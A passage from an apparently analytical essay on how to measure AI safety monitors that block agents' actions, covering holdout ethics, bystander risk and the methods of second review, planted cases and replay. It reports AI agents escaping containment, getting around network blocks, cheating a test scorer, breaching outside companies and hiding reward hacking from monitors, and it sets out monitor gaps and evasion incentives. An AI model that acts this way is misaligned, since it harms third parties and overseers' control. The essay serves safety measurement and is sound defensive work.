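The purpose of a test determines who benefits from its risk. If Meta finds that its enforcement against some kind of abuse barely works, it can improve that enforcement, and users benefit. If TikTok finds that a safeguard reduces its daily users, it may be tempted to weaken the safeguard. A company does have a legitimate interest in a safeguard's downsides, and the operator of a monitor has to measure the work lost to wrong blocks. But lost work harms the user, while less time spent on TikTok harms the company and may benefit the user.

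A control group of 15 million people is also far larger than most questions require. If half of all users open the app on a given day, a company could use a group that size to measure that share to within 0.025 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With a group of 150,000, it could measure the share to within 0.25 points while exposing 99% fewer people. It would need the larger group only to detect very small changes or very rare harms. Since the document gives the impact on daily users as a reason for withholding the safeguard, TikTok may have wanted to detect small changes in engagement.

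How the risk is distributed depends on what each company withheld. Meta's holdout delays action on individual posts, so the extra exposure is likely to be spread over many people, although someone a post attacks by name may bear most of the harm. TikTok's experiment removed the protection from the same people day after day, which makes it possible to detect effects that build up over time but also lets the harm build up. An operator who switches off a monitor for whole accounts to measure its full effect would concentrate the risk in the same way.

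### What a user can agree to

An operator could avoid much of the trouble over TikTok by asking users to volunteer. Someone who lets an agent work on their own files can reasonably agree to let a few blocked commands run if they understand what might happen. A programmer can judge an offer such as "one blocked command in a hundred may run in this folder, and we will restore any lost files". A person who can't read the commands would be agreeing to something they can't evaluate, and a general line in the terms of service wouldn't change that.

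Asking for volunteers can distort the result. Meyer and colleagues warn that people who dislike experiments are less likely to join them, so the participants are less typical. Users who volunteer for releases may keep better backups than those who decline. The trial would then underestimate the harm that the monitor prevents for everyone else.

A bigger difficulty is that an agent's actions often affect people other than its user. These examples assume that the user has agreed to a release:

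| Released action | Who could be harmed | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a file in the user's own project | The user | The user's |
| Rewrite the history of a shared code repository | The user's colleagues | The team's or the employer's |
| Copy customer records to an outside address | The customers | The customers' |
| Try stolen passwords on another company's server | That company and its customers | That company's, and its customers' if their data are at risk |

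A user can accept a risk to their own interests but not to somebody else's. In the second row, an employer can usually agree to the risk because it owns the repository and can pay for the repair. In the third, the employer holds the records, but customers would suffer most of the harm if a criminal used them for identity theft. Those customers may have agreed to let the company store their data, but that doesn't mean they agreed to an experiment that might leak it.

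In the last row, the user's consent is irrelevant. A company can permit attacks on its own systems, as it does when it hires security testers, but someone has to ask it first. The operator often can't ask, because it doesn't know which system an agent will try to reach. In the cybersecurity exercises described earlier, Anthropic did not intend its models to attack real companies.

### Risks to bystanders

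A bystander is someone exposed to a study's risks who has not enrolled in it or agreed to it. Medical research rules protect bystanders much less than participants. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, writes that American rules set no specific limits on research risks to bystanders and do not require their consent. In his earlier article on environmental research, Resnik reports that some writers doubt whether ethics boards should consider such risks at all. Others answer that researchers have a duty to avoid harming anyone.

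The gap in protection between participants and bystanders is hard to justify. As Steel notes, the legal scholar Holly Fernandez Lynch has argued that the two groups matter equally, so protecting them unequally needs an explanation. Bystanders seem to have the stronger claim to protection, since a participant can read the consent form and refuse.

Risk to third parties has received most attention in studies that deliberately infect volunteers, who might pass the disease on. An ethics report on proposed studies of the Zika virus held that researchers must reduce this risk to "near-zero", because third parties generally can't know about it, protect themselves or consent. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020) reviewed the literature and interviewed 45 scientists and ethicists for *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings*. They still list third-party risk among the unresolved issues, including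 whether researchers may accept more of it where the disease is already common.

A possible reason for accepting more risk where many people are already infected is that one extra infection adds little to the danger. Roughly the same applies to software. One more automated login attempt adds little risk to a public website that already receives thousands a day, whereas a single released command could be the only serious threat that a hospital's internal database faces all year. However, this reasoning concerns only added risk, and it would not excuse an operator whose agent broke into the website.

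Steel argues that researchers do not need every bystander's consent. Nearly all research affects outsiders, even if it only makes parking near the clinic harder, so giving each of them a veto would end research. People also impose small risks on others in ordinary life. Drivers, for example, slightly endanger every pedestrian they pass without asking permission. In Steel's view, communities use their laws to decide which risks to allow, and researchers in a democracy who follow those laws already have the community's permission.

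This is a good reason not to demand unanimous consent for a holdout, but it gives an operator less freedom than it may seem to. The law permits driving under detailed rules, including licenses, speed limits and compulsory insurance, but there are no comparable rules for when a company may let an agent carry out a flagged action. Many countries also prohibit unauthorized access to computers, so some releases would break the laws that are supposed to provide the community's permission. Unlike ordinary driving, a trial of releases also consists entirely of actions that were flagged as potentially dangerous.

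The near-zero standard fits a release better, though it is demanding. Suppose an operator plans 500 releases and wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of them harms an outsider. Each release may then carry a risk of no more than about 2 in a million. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 1.5 million releases without harm to confirm such a low rate from outcomes alone. A trial of 500 releases cannot show that it meets this standard, so the operator has to rely on barriers that keep the effects away from outsiders, such as cutting off the agent's network access and removing other people's data from the machine.

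That standard would exclude many of the actions an operator most wants to learn about, such as sending data to unfamiliar addresses. One could argue for a looser standard if the trial would protect many more outsiders later, but the outsiders it harmed would still have had no say or warning, and the operator would have chosen to expose them. A looser standard is easier to defend when the possible harm to outsiders is minor and can be fully repaired.

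Jamrozik and Selgelid add a practical reason for caution. Severe harm in one high-risk infection study could stop all such studies, including the safe and useful ones. The TikTok case could have a similar effect. The senators demanded a list of every US experiment since 2019 in which TikTok withheld, delayed or reduced a protection. That list would include both harmless and dangerous tests, and a company that expects public anger over both may stop measuring its safeguards.

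### Telling people about the holdout

Simonsohn advises companies to tell users about A/B tests, arguing that users do not mind tests that do them no harm. That may be too optimistic. Vogt and colleagues mention separate work in which many people objected to an experiment even when its description said that participants would give consent. Meyer and colleagues fear that companies that expect such objections will either skip the test or run it secretly. Secrecy also carries risks for companies. TikTok's undisclosed control group became part of the case against it.

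Users who are told that a monitor sometimes lets flagged actions through can protect themselves by making a backup, keeping the agent away from important files or leaving the trial. A notice specific enough to act on also corrects a promise that would otherwise be false. Meta's explanation does this only in part, because a person attacked in a hateful post cannot tell whether Meta has delayed removing it.

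Advance notice can also change the outcome the operator wants to measure. If half of the users make extra backups, released deletions will do less damage than before. One remedy is to describe the trial in advance but wait until it ends to reveal which actions the operator released. The health communication overview recommends a similar debriefing when advance disclosure would spoil an experiment, but people who learn of a test only after it ends have had no chance to refuse.

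A notice to users won't reach bystanders whom nobody can identify beforehand. But an operator can still tell people afterward if a released action affected them, repair what it can and compensate them for the rest. Someone whose password was exposed, for example, needs to be told so they can change it. To do this, the operator has to record where each released action went and whose data it touched.

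## Does blocking hide what an AI model would do?

Besides showing how much harm a monitor prevents and how many of its blocks are wrong, releasing flagged actions can show what the model would have done. When a monitor blocks an agent's first step toward something dangerous, the developer sees the attempt but does not learn how far the agent would have gone. An agent blocked while searching for access tokens might have stopped after the search, or it might have gone on to break into another company's systems.

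### The argument against blocking

A 2026 post on an AI safety forum makes this a general argument against monitors that block actions. It compares two worlds. In one, OpenAI has safeguards that stop its models from attacking another company, and nobody learns that the models would have attacked. In the other, the models attack, cause real damage, and set off an outside investigation and a public debate. The author prefers the second world, which is roughly what happened in July 2026.

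The argument has four premises:

- Blocking cuts off the most informative sequences of actions, because misbehavior builds up over a long session and the early steps can look innocent.
- Attempts alarm people less than completed acts. A company that catches an attempt may stop the test and tell nobody, and the public may dismiss a reported attempt as marketing.
- Good blocking lets developers tolerate worse models, since a model that can't do damage is less urgent to fix.
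- Present models are too weak for their misbehavior to end in catastrophe. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover below 0.01% and would switch blocking on for any model that assessors put above 0.1%.

The post illustrates the trade with figures that the author made up:

| | Blocking on | Blocking off |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident that kills ten people | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Chance of discovering the problem if a model could cause such an incident | 10% | 90% |

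With these figures, switching blocking off multiplies the risk by 100 and the chance of discovery by nine. The extra risk is about 0.001 expected deaths. If one model in a hundred could cause such an incident, there are about 0.12 expected deaths for each additional discovery, which looks low. But the figures leave out incidents that kill more than ten people. If switching blocking off also adds a one-in-a-million chance of an event that kills a million people, there are about 125 expected deaths for each additional discovery. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that catastrophe is very unlikely.

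The author concedes that companies will not give up blocking, and recommends that they keep it and play out the most serious blocked actions in simulation.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test without the classifiers that normally block such activity because it wanted to measure the models' full ability (OpenAI, 2026), and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Agents got out of that environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. They were looking for material that would help them cheat on the test.

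METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior without taking payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

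Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to some internal data sets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents also downloaded four private code repositories. On other services, they used four accounts whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Fortune (2026) called the attack "the first significant autonomous AI hack".

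Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own model on July 20 and disclosed this the next day. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since restricted network access and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluations. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) quotes Lieu citing the incident as a reason for it.

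OpenAI deliberately removed one safeguard and relied on another. The second one failed, and agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody at the company had decided to allow. The same could happen to any operator who releases flagged actions inside a confined environment, because the harm stays limited only if the confinement holds.

### Would a block have hidden this?

The incident gives some support to the idea that blocking cuts off sequences of actions that would be informative. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A monitor that ended each session at the first suspicious command could have prevented the agents from organizing, and OpenAI might not have learned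 that they would.

However, a block does not have to end the session. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from accessing the internet, the agent found a way around them. This showed that it was willing to defeat a safeguard, which an open connection would not have shown. Anthropic's auto mode also lets an agent continue after a block, so its developers can see whether the agent gives up or tries something worse.

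Much of the evidence was also available before the breach. When OpenAI later searched the models' reasoning from past training runs, it found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had increased during training. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The METR and Redwood investigation did not assess this claim, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its scope. If the claim is right, OpenAI could have learned a good deal by reading its records, without anyone being harmed.

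The test conditions also make the incident a poor guide to how the models would behave for customers. In an evaluation created after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of its consumer products. Removing safeguards can show what a model is able to do, but it can also exaggerate how often the model would act that way in ordinary use.

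### Do attempts alarm people less?

OpenAI's staff reacted mildly to early signs. On June 27, a security tool alerted them to suspicious network activity. They traced it to agents in the ExploitGym test, which were using an internal service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of that service. The responders took it offline and closed the weaknesses they had found, but testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI shut down the research model only after an outside company had suffered a breach.

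Kulveit (2025) predicted something like this in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*. Kulveit distinguishes evidence that reaches the public from evidence that reaches only a company's safety team, and expects companies to describe averted attacks in vague, reassuring terms. A completed attack has a victim who can speak publicly about it, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

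But the public doesn't always hear promptly about completed attacks either. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during tests by the security firm Irregular, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Irregular says it told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July about breaches at all four, as Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. The public didn't learn of Google's until September.

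Publicity doesn't guarantee that people draw the right lesson, either. Lawfare argues that OpenAI's presentation of the Hugging Face breach also served as a product demonstration. Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did. A duty to report serious attempts would make public some of what now comes out only when there is a victim, though these reports might cause less alarm than an actual attack.

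There is less evidence that blocking makes developers tolerate worse models. OpenAI's trust in its isolated environment allowed it to run a badly behaved model with other safeguards off, but it later announced changes to how it trains models as well as stronger containment. The forum post's author doubts that the extra work on training will last, and it is too early to tell whether it will.

### Greenblatt's replies

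Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued against Kulveit in the comments on the 2025 essay. Kulveit thinks society already has many defenses against a takeover, so most of the attacks that safeguards prevent would have failed anyway and served as warnings. Greenblatt expects that looking for misbehavior produces more useful evidence than not looking. A model might secretly sabotage research or run an unauthorized copy of itself inside the company, and only the company could catch either.

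Greenblatt acknowledged that a successful escape might cause more alarm than a failed one, but he considered it "pretty unlikely" that a weak AI would escape and cause obvious damage while trying to gain power. The forum post quotes the passage and says that almost exactly this happened.

Greenblatt did underestimate how soon a visible escape would occur and how much it would matter. But the July incident fits his scenario less closely than the post suggests. He was describing an AI that seeks power as a long-term strategy, and he separately discussed an AI that might cause chaos without such a strategy. The agents in July were trying to cheat on a test, and the post itself says that current models are not schemers. The incident also provides no evidence about hidden sabotage, where Greenblatt's case for catching misbehavior early is strongest.

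The post compares two worlds but omits a third, in which OpenAI stops the attack and publishes a full account. The author thinks people would have shrugged at that account, which is plausible given how OpenAI's staff responded in June. But this is a guess about an outcome nobody observed, much like a guess about what a blocked action would have done.

### Judging the policy by one outcome

The author's preference for the world with the attack depends on how the attack turned out. Suppose the agents had a one in ten chance of disabling a hospital's computers instead. Nine times out of ten, the damage would still have been mild and the author could have written the same post. One good result is weak evidence about whether the risk was worth taking, especially when most of the expected harm comes from rare disasters.

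A later model could also do more damage. The author considers it possible that a hundred times as many agents, each ten times as competent, would have taken over the world to stop anyone from interfering with their scores. To limit this risk, the author would switch blocking on when assessors think a model is dangerous enough. But the author also calls current auditing bad and guesses that OpenAI's auditors would have considered an attack like this one very unlikely. The policy therefore needs better assessors than the author thinks companies have.

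The people who suffered the harm had not agreed to it. This is the bystander problem again, with no limit on the harm and no plan for compensation. One commenter on Kulveit's essay called it "naïvely evil" to knowingly allow a medium-sized catastrophe. Kulveit answered that he was not telling anyone to create warnings deliberately. He compared the situation to a dam that holds back small floods but not large ones, which may encourage people to build close to the river, so a large flood does more damage. The commenter replied that refusing to build the dam means letting existing houses flood on the basis of a prediction about where other people will build.

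An AI company has less of an excuse for allowing harm than someone who declines to build a dam, because the company runs the agents that cause the harm. Greenblatt raised a related problem for Kulveit's view. If visible harm is valuable because it prompts society to act, then publishing the weights of a powerful autonomous AI so that anyone could run it might seem even better. Greenblatt objected that too many people would die.

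### Can blocking teach concealment?

The forum post also warns that blocking during training could produce models that hide their misbehavior. Clumsy deception would disappear early, and developers might notice a problem only once a model was skilled enough to evade the monitor.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the incentives behind this worry. An agent earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If breaking a rule still brings more reward on average than obeying it, training favors breaking the rule. In a simple version, let g be the extra reward from a violation, d the chance of detection and L the penalty. The violation pays when

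g > d · L

With g = 1 and L = 2, a violation loses 0.6 on average when the monitor detects 80% of them. If the agent learns to evade the monitor and detection falls to 20%, a violation gains 0.6 on average. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe, and that better monitors help but do not remove the incentive.

A block without a penalty works differently. It takes away the gain from a detected violation, and the agent loses only the effort of trying, c. An attempt then pays when

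(1 − d) · g > d · c

If a successful violation earns 1 and a failed attempt loses 0.1, an attempt still earns 0.12 on average when the monitor catches 80% of them. Training would therefore encourage attempts, particularly those the monitor misses. But without any block or penalty, every violation earns the full reward. OpenAI found cases of this in the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. One agent gained access to a program it was supposed to recreate, copied it, and earned a reward. Leaving blocks out of training may keep misbehavior visible, but it can also teach the model to misbehave more.

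When a monitor blocks an agent that is already in use, the block does not change the underlying model unless the company later trains on the record of the session. The agent may still look for another route during that session.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides related evidence from a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes earned reward through shortcuts its developers had not intended, which researchers call reward hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

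If there had been 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by 26%, the silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46 and the acknowledged ones fallen from 89 to 80. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, but not that it made the model hack more.

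A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by writing something else and then taking the same action. That doesn't work against a monitor that blocks actions and judges only the command, because the agent would have to disguise or change a dangerous command to get it through. Blocking does create the same incentive to hide reasoning when the monitor reads that reasoning and blocks affect reward in training, since the agent then gets more reward by leaving out whatever would trigger a block. Anthropic's auto mode classifier avoids this incentive because it does not see the agent's prose.

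Penalties on reasoning do not always have a large effect. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training and found little sign that this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The danger probably depends on how strong the penalty is, how long it lasts and how much the model gains from hiding something.

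### Incidents and estimates

Someone who accepts the forum post's argument might stop blocking altogether, which in the earlier example would let through all 400 harmful flagged actions a day. Someone who wants to measure a monitor might instead release a random share of flagged actions. If that share were 5%, about 20 harmful actions a day would get through.

Never blocking and randomly releasing some flagged actions also yield different information. Without blocking, the operator could in principle count every outcome, but the post's argument relies on an incident bad enough to get people's attention. Such an incident proves that a model can do something. Because it is known for its severity, it can't be used to estimate how often the model does such things or how much harm a monitor would prevent. Random releases with known probabilities can provide those estimates, but an estimated harm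 rate of, say, 2% is unlikely to lead to a bill in Congress.

Random releases are also a poor way to learn how far a model would go, because a long attack may require many flagged steps. If the operator releases each flagged step independently with a probability of 5%, an attack with five such steps has about a 1 in 3.2 million chance of finishing. Deciding once at random for the whole session raises the chance to 1 in 20, but then all the harm in that session can occur.

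Even that would not have been enough to study the Hugging Face attack, because agents in separate sessions shared tools and copied one another. The 700 agents that joined were therefore far from 700 independent observations. To estimate how often such attacks happen, OpenAI would have had to randomize entire evaluation runs, each involving hundreds of agents and risking another breach.

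## Measuring a monitor without allowing the harm

Releasing flagged actions can do serious harm, so an operator has good reason to try safer measurements first. By the earlier formula, a monitor is worth having when πa > (1 − π)w, where π is its precision, a is the average harm averted per correct block, and w is the average loss per wrong block. An operator can estimate π and w without releasing anything, but a is harder to estimate because it depends on events that the blocks prevented.

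### Second review of blocked actions

In a second review, the operator draws a random sample of blocked actions and has experts judge whether each block was correct. If the experts judge 160 of 400 sampled blocks correct, the estimated precision is 40%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. At three minutes per action, the review takes 20 hours.

Evaluating a monitor requires checking whether its blocks were correct, not just counting them. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but the share would be the same if all of those blocks had been wrong.

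A second review also narrows the possible range for recall. Liu and colleagues explain that without assumptions about which outcomes are missing, an analyst can generally narrow the answer only to a range. In the earlier example, the monitor blocked 1,000 actions and let 100 harmful ones through. If nobody judges the blocked actions, recall could be anywhere from 0% to 91%. If reviewers estimate precision at 35% to 45%, recall must be between about 78% and 82%.

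These figures depend on the reviewers' accuracy. Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of harmful actions but also mistake 10% of harmless ones for harmful. If the monitor's precision is really 40%, they will report 42%, which is close enough. If it is really 5%, they will report 14%. An operator who knows both error rates can correct the result:

true precision = (reported precision − 0.10) / 0.80

To learn the error rates, the operator can mix in some cases whose correct answers it already knows.

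Outside experts may also misjudge what the user wanted. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its auto mode classifier had let through. In most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily approved a force push. An expert reading the same request could make the same mistake, so it helps to ask the users themselves about some of the sampled blocks.

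Using an AI model as the second reviewer is cheaper, but the model can share the first monitor's weaknesses or be misled by the agent's excuses. Anthropic tested an after-the-fact monitor on the records of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions because Claude's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

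Reviewers can estimate w from the log by timing what the agent did after each wrong block. Anthropic says the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block in auto mode. Reviewers can make a rough estimate of a by looking beyond the log, for instance by checking whether a backup existed when the agent tried to delete a file. But they would still have to guess whether anyone would have noticed the loss in time to use the backup.

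### Planted cases

An operator can test a monitor with planted cases, which are harmless imitations of dangerous actions, and count how many it catches. Reviewing blocked actions a second time can't find the dangerous actions the monitor allowed. Reviewing allowed actions at random is inefficient, since a sample of 1,000 from the earlier example would contain about two harmful ones.

Anthropic used planted cases to compare auto mode with human approval. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because a careful person who saw mostly safe commands would also approve nearly all of them. When a planted command is known to be dangerous, evaluators can count any approval as an error.

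The company hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study. They worked in a special test environment and were not told which behavior the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing dangerous, because only the text had changed. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

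| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than auto mode blocked alone. Testers also became less careful, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

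A gap this large is good evidence that auto mode catches obvious dangers more often than people clicking through prompts do. It is weaker evidence about programmers working on their own projects, who have more to lose than a paid tester but don't know that anyone is evaluating them. The results also leave out how often testers and auto mode refused harmless commands, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053.

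Planted cases reveal more about a monitor's value if the operator runs them both with and without it. Anthropic commissioned such a test from Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

| Agent | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
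| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

With monitors on, a smaller share of attacks succeeded against the Claude setup than against the OpenAI one, but the OpenAI monitor made the bigger difference. It prevented about 13 successful attacks per 100 attempts, while Claude's auto mode prevented fewer than one per 1,000 because the Claude models had already resisted nearly all of them. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its monitor, so the figures may not describe current products. They still illustrate why a monitor's catch rate differs from its counterfactual value.

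### How realistic are the planted cases?

A monitor may miss real dangers more often than synthetic ones. Before launching auto mode, Anthropic tested its classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 5.7% of the synthetic attempts and 17% of the real actions.

Part of the gap may come from the type of danger, since the synthetic set contained only data leaks. The real set is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for its 17% miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic could collect only 52 real examples because Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody had to notice. The choice of figure matters because a monitor that correctly blocks 400 actions a day would let through about 24 harmful ones at a miss rate of 5.7%, but about 82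 at 17%.

Deliberate attacks can be harder to catch than ordinary mistakes. In a two-week project with Anthropic, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved its classifier, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some attacks secret from Anthropic so that it couldn't tune the classifier to them, and the improved classifier caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

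The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) thinks companies publish too little about such tests. Its paper *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* covers monitors that review the work of a company's own agents after it is done. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after later filters discard some of the flags. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees flag independently, but if employees notice only obvious misbehavior, the monitor could still miss subtler cases.

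A missing step can make a large difference. Suppose a company monitors 80% of its agents' activity, the monitor flags 90% of attacks in that activity, later filters pass on 70% of those flags, and human reviewers recognize 80% of the attacks they see. The company catches

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 40%

of attacks, although it could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90%. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because the other figures mean little otherwise.

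A company needs to check separately whether its agents' actions reach the monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring, which missed all the calls that agents made to subagents. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A company won't discover such gaps by feeding planted cases directly into its monitor. It has to start the cases where real agents work and see whether the monitor receives them.

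### Replaying an action in a copy

An operator can use replay to try to learn what a blocked action would have led to. The operator restores a copy of the environment to an earlier state, runs a different action from there, and observes the result.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used replay to test whether AI models can correct other agents' mistakes. The agents, which ran on small models, worked in a simulated back office for an online retailer. They refunded customers, handled product recalls and corrected stock records, and a program checked the final state of the records. When an agent failed, the test went as follows:

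1. Another model studies the failed run and names one step and one replacement action.
2. The software restores the back office to its state just before that step. It repeats every earlier action and checks that each response is identical.
3. It carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent continue alone. It does this five times, because the agent may behave differently each time.
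4. It restores the same state again, repeats the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue five times. These are the placebo runs.
5. It subtracts the success rate of the placebo runs from the success rate after the replacement. Canale and Soulis call the result causal repair.

The placebo is needed because an agent sometimes recovers without help. When Canale and Soulis replayed the agents' own actions from random steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, although all the original runs had failed. Without a placebo, a useless correction would have received credit for those successes.

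In one failed run, an agent was compensating a customer for late deliveries, and the required email was missing or incomplete. Seven models replaced the email. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five placebo runs, for a causal repair of 80 points. Another model changed a refund amount one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of five placebo runs from that step, so the correction scored −60.

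These results are a reason for caution about second reviews. Across 13 models, a model's agreement with the others about where a run went wrong correlated at only 0.43 with causal repair. The sample is small, but reviewers can evidently agree on the mistake without knowing how to fix it.

Canale and Soulis also tested live supervision. The supervising model saw each irreversible action before it ran and could replace one action per run. It did not know whether the run would fail, and 25 of the 87 runs would have succeeded without intervention. After a deduction of five points for each intervention, the best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate by an average of 29.1 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, scored 27.5, which was not significantly different.

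Four models worked both as supervisors and as diagnosers on the same 62 failing runs. The table gives their causal repair in points, without the charge for intervening:

| Model | Diagnosing after the failure | Supervising live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol was statistically significant (p = 0.002). As a supervisor, it tended to intervene early, and in 81% of its interventions on failing runs it made the agent read a document or record instead of correcting the pending action. The agent could then still make the same mistake. A model that explains past incidents well may therefore not be a good live monitor. The evidence comes from one simulated office and agents making honest mistakes, so it may not apply to agents trying to get around the supervisor.

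### Using replay to value a block

An operator can adapt this method by replacing the flagged action with the monitor's block message. The harm averted by the block is then

average harm when the copy allows the action − average harm when the copy blocks it

In a copy, unlike in ordinary use, the operator can observe the harm both when the action goes ahead and when the monitor blocks it, including any damage the agent does by another route after a block. Suppose the agent damages the copy in four of five runs when the action goes ahead and in one of five when the monitor blocks it. The block then reduces the estimated risk of damage by 60 percentage points. Five runs of each kind are too few for a firm conclusion about one action, but if the operator does the same for 200 randomly chosen blocks and averages the estimated effects, the noise from rerunning the agent falls to about two percentage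 points.

The estimate covers only what the copy contains. Canale and Soulis could exactly restore their back office because it was a small program with no outside connections. An operator can often copy a code repository or a test database, but not another company's server or a customer who receives a mistaken email. Copying production data also creates a privacy risk.

The operator must decide which differences between the runs count as harm. Xu (2026) faced this problem in *The Oversight Gap* when comparing two runs of a system to detect whether it had leaked one customer's data to another. Comparing only the requested information caught 99.7% of leaks in that information but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Comparing the whole response caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean responses, because a model words its answers differently each time. Similarly,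 a replay that checks only for deleted files could miss a copied password.

Some questions can be answered by replaying only part of an incident. Anthropic investigated its cybersecurity incidents by rerunning models from chosen points in the recorded transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence. In one incident, an internal research model had stopped its attack once it realized the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was probably lucky. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. The model acted against the company's site in about 69% of reruns. That fell to about 23% with an added banner forbidding access, and to zero with a forceful note from the operator. Such experiments can help estimate what an agent would do next,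 but not how much damage would follow.

Developers can also test a monitor on records of past incidents that happened when it was not running. Anthropic applied auto mode's classifier to the records of three incidents and found that it would have blocked 66% of the actions in one, 55% in another and 7% in the third. In limited reruns that continued from the point where an action was blocked, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, but Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. Because nothing had blocked the original actions, Anthropic knew what harm they had led to. But three incidents, all chosen because something had gone wrong, cannot show how often the monitor prevents harm in ordinary use.

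### Simulations and imagined outcomes

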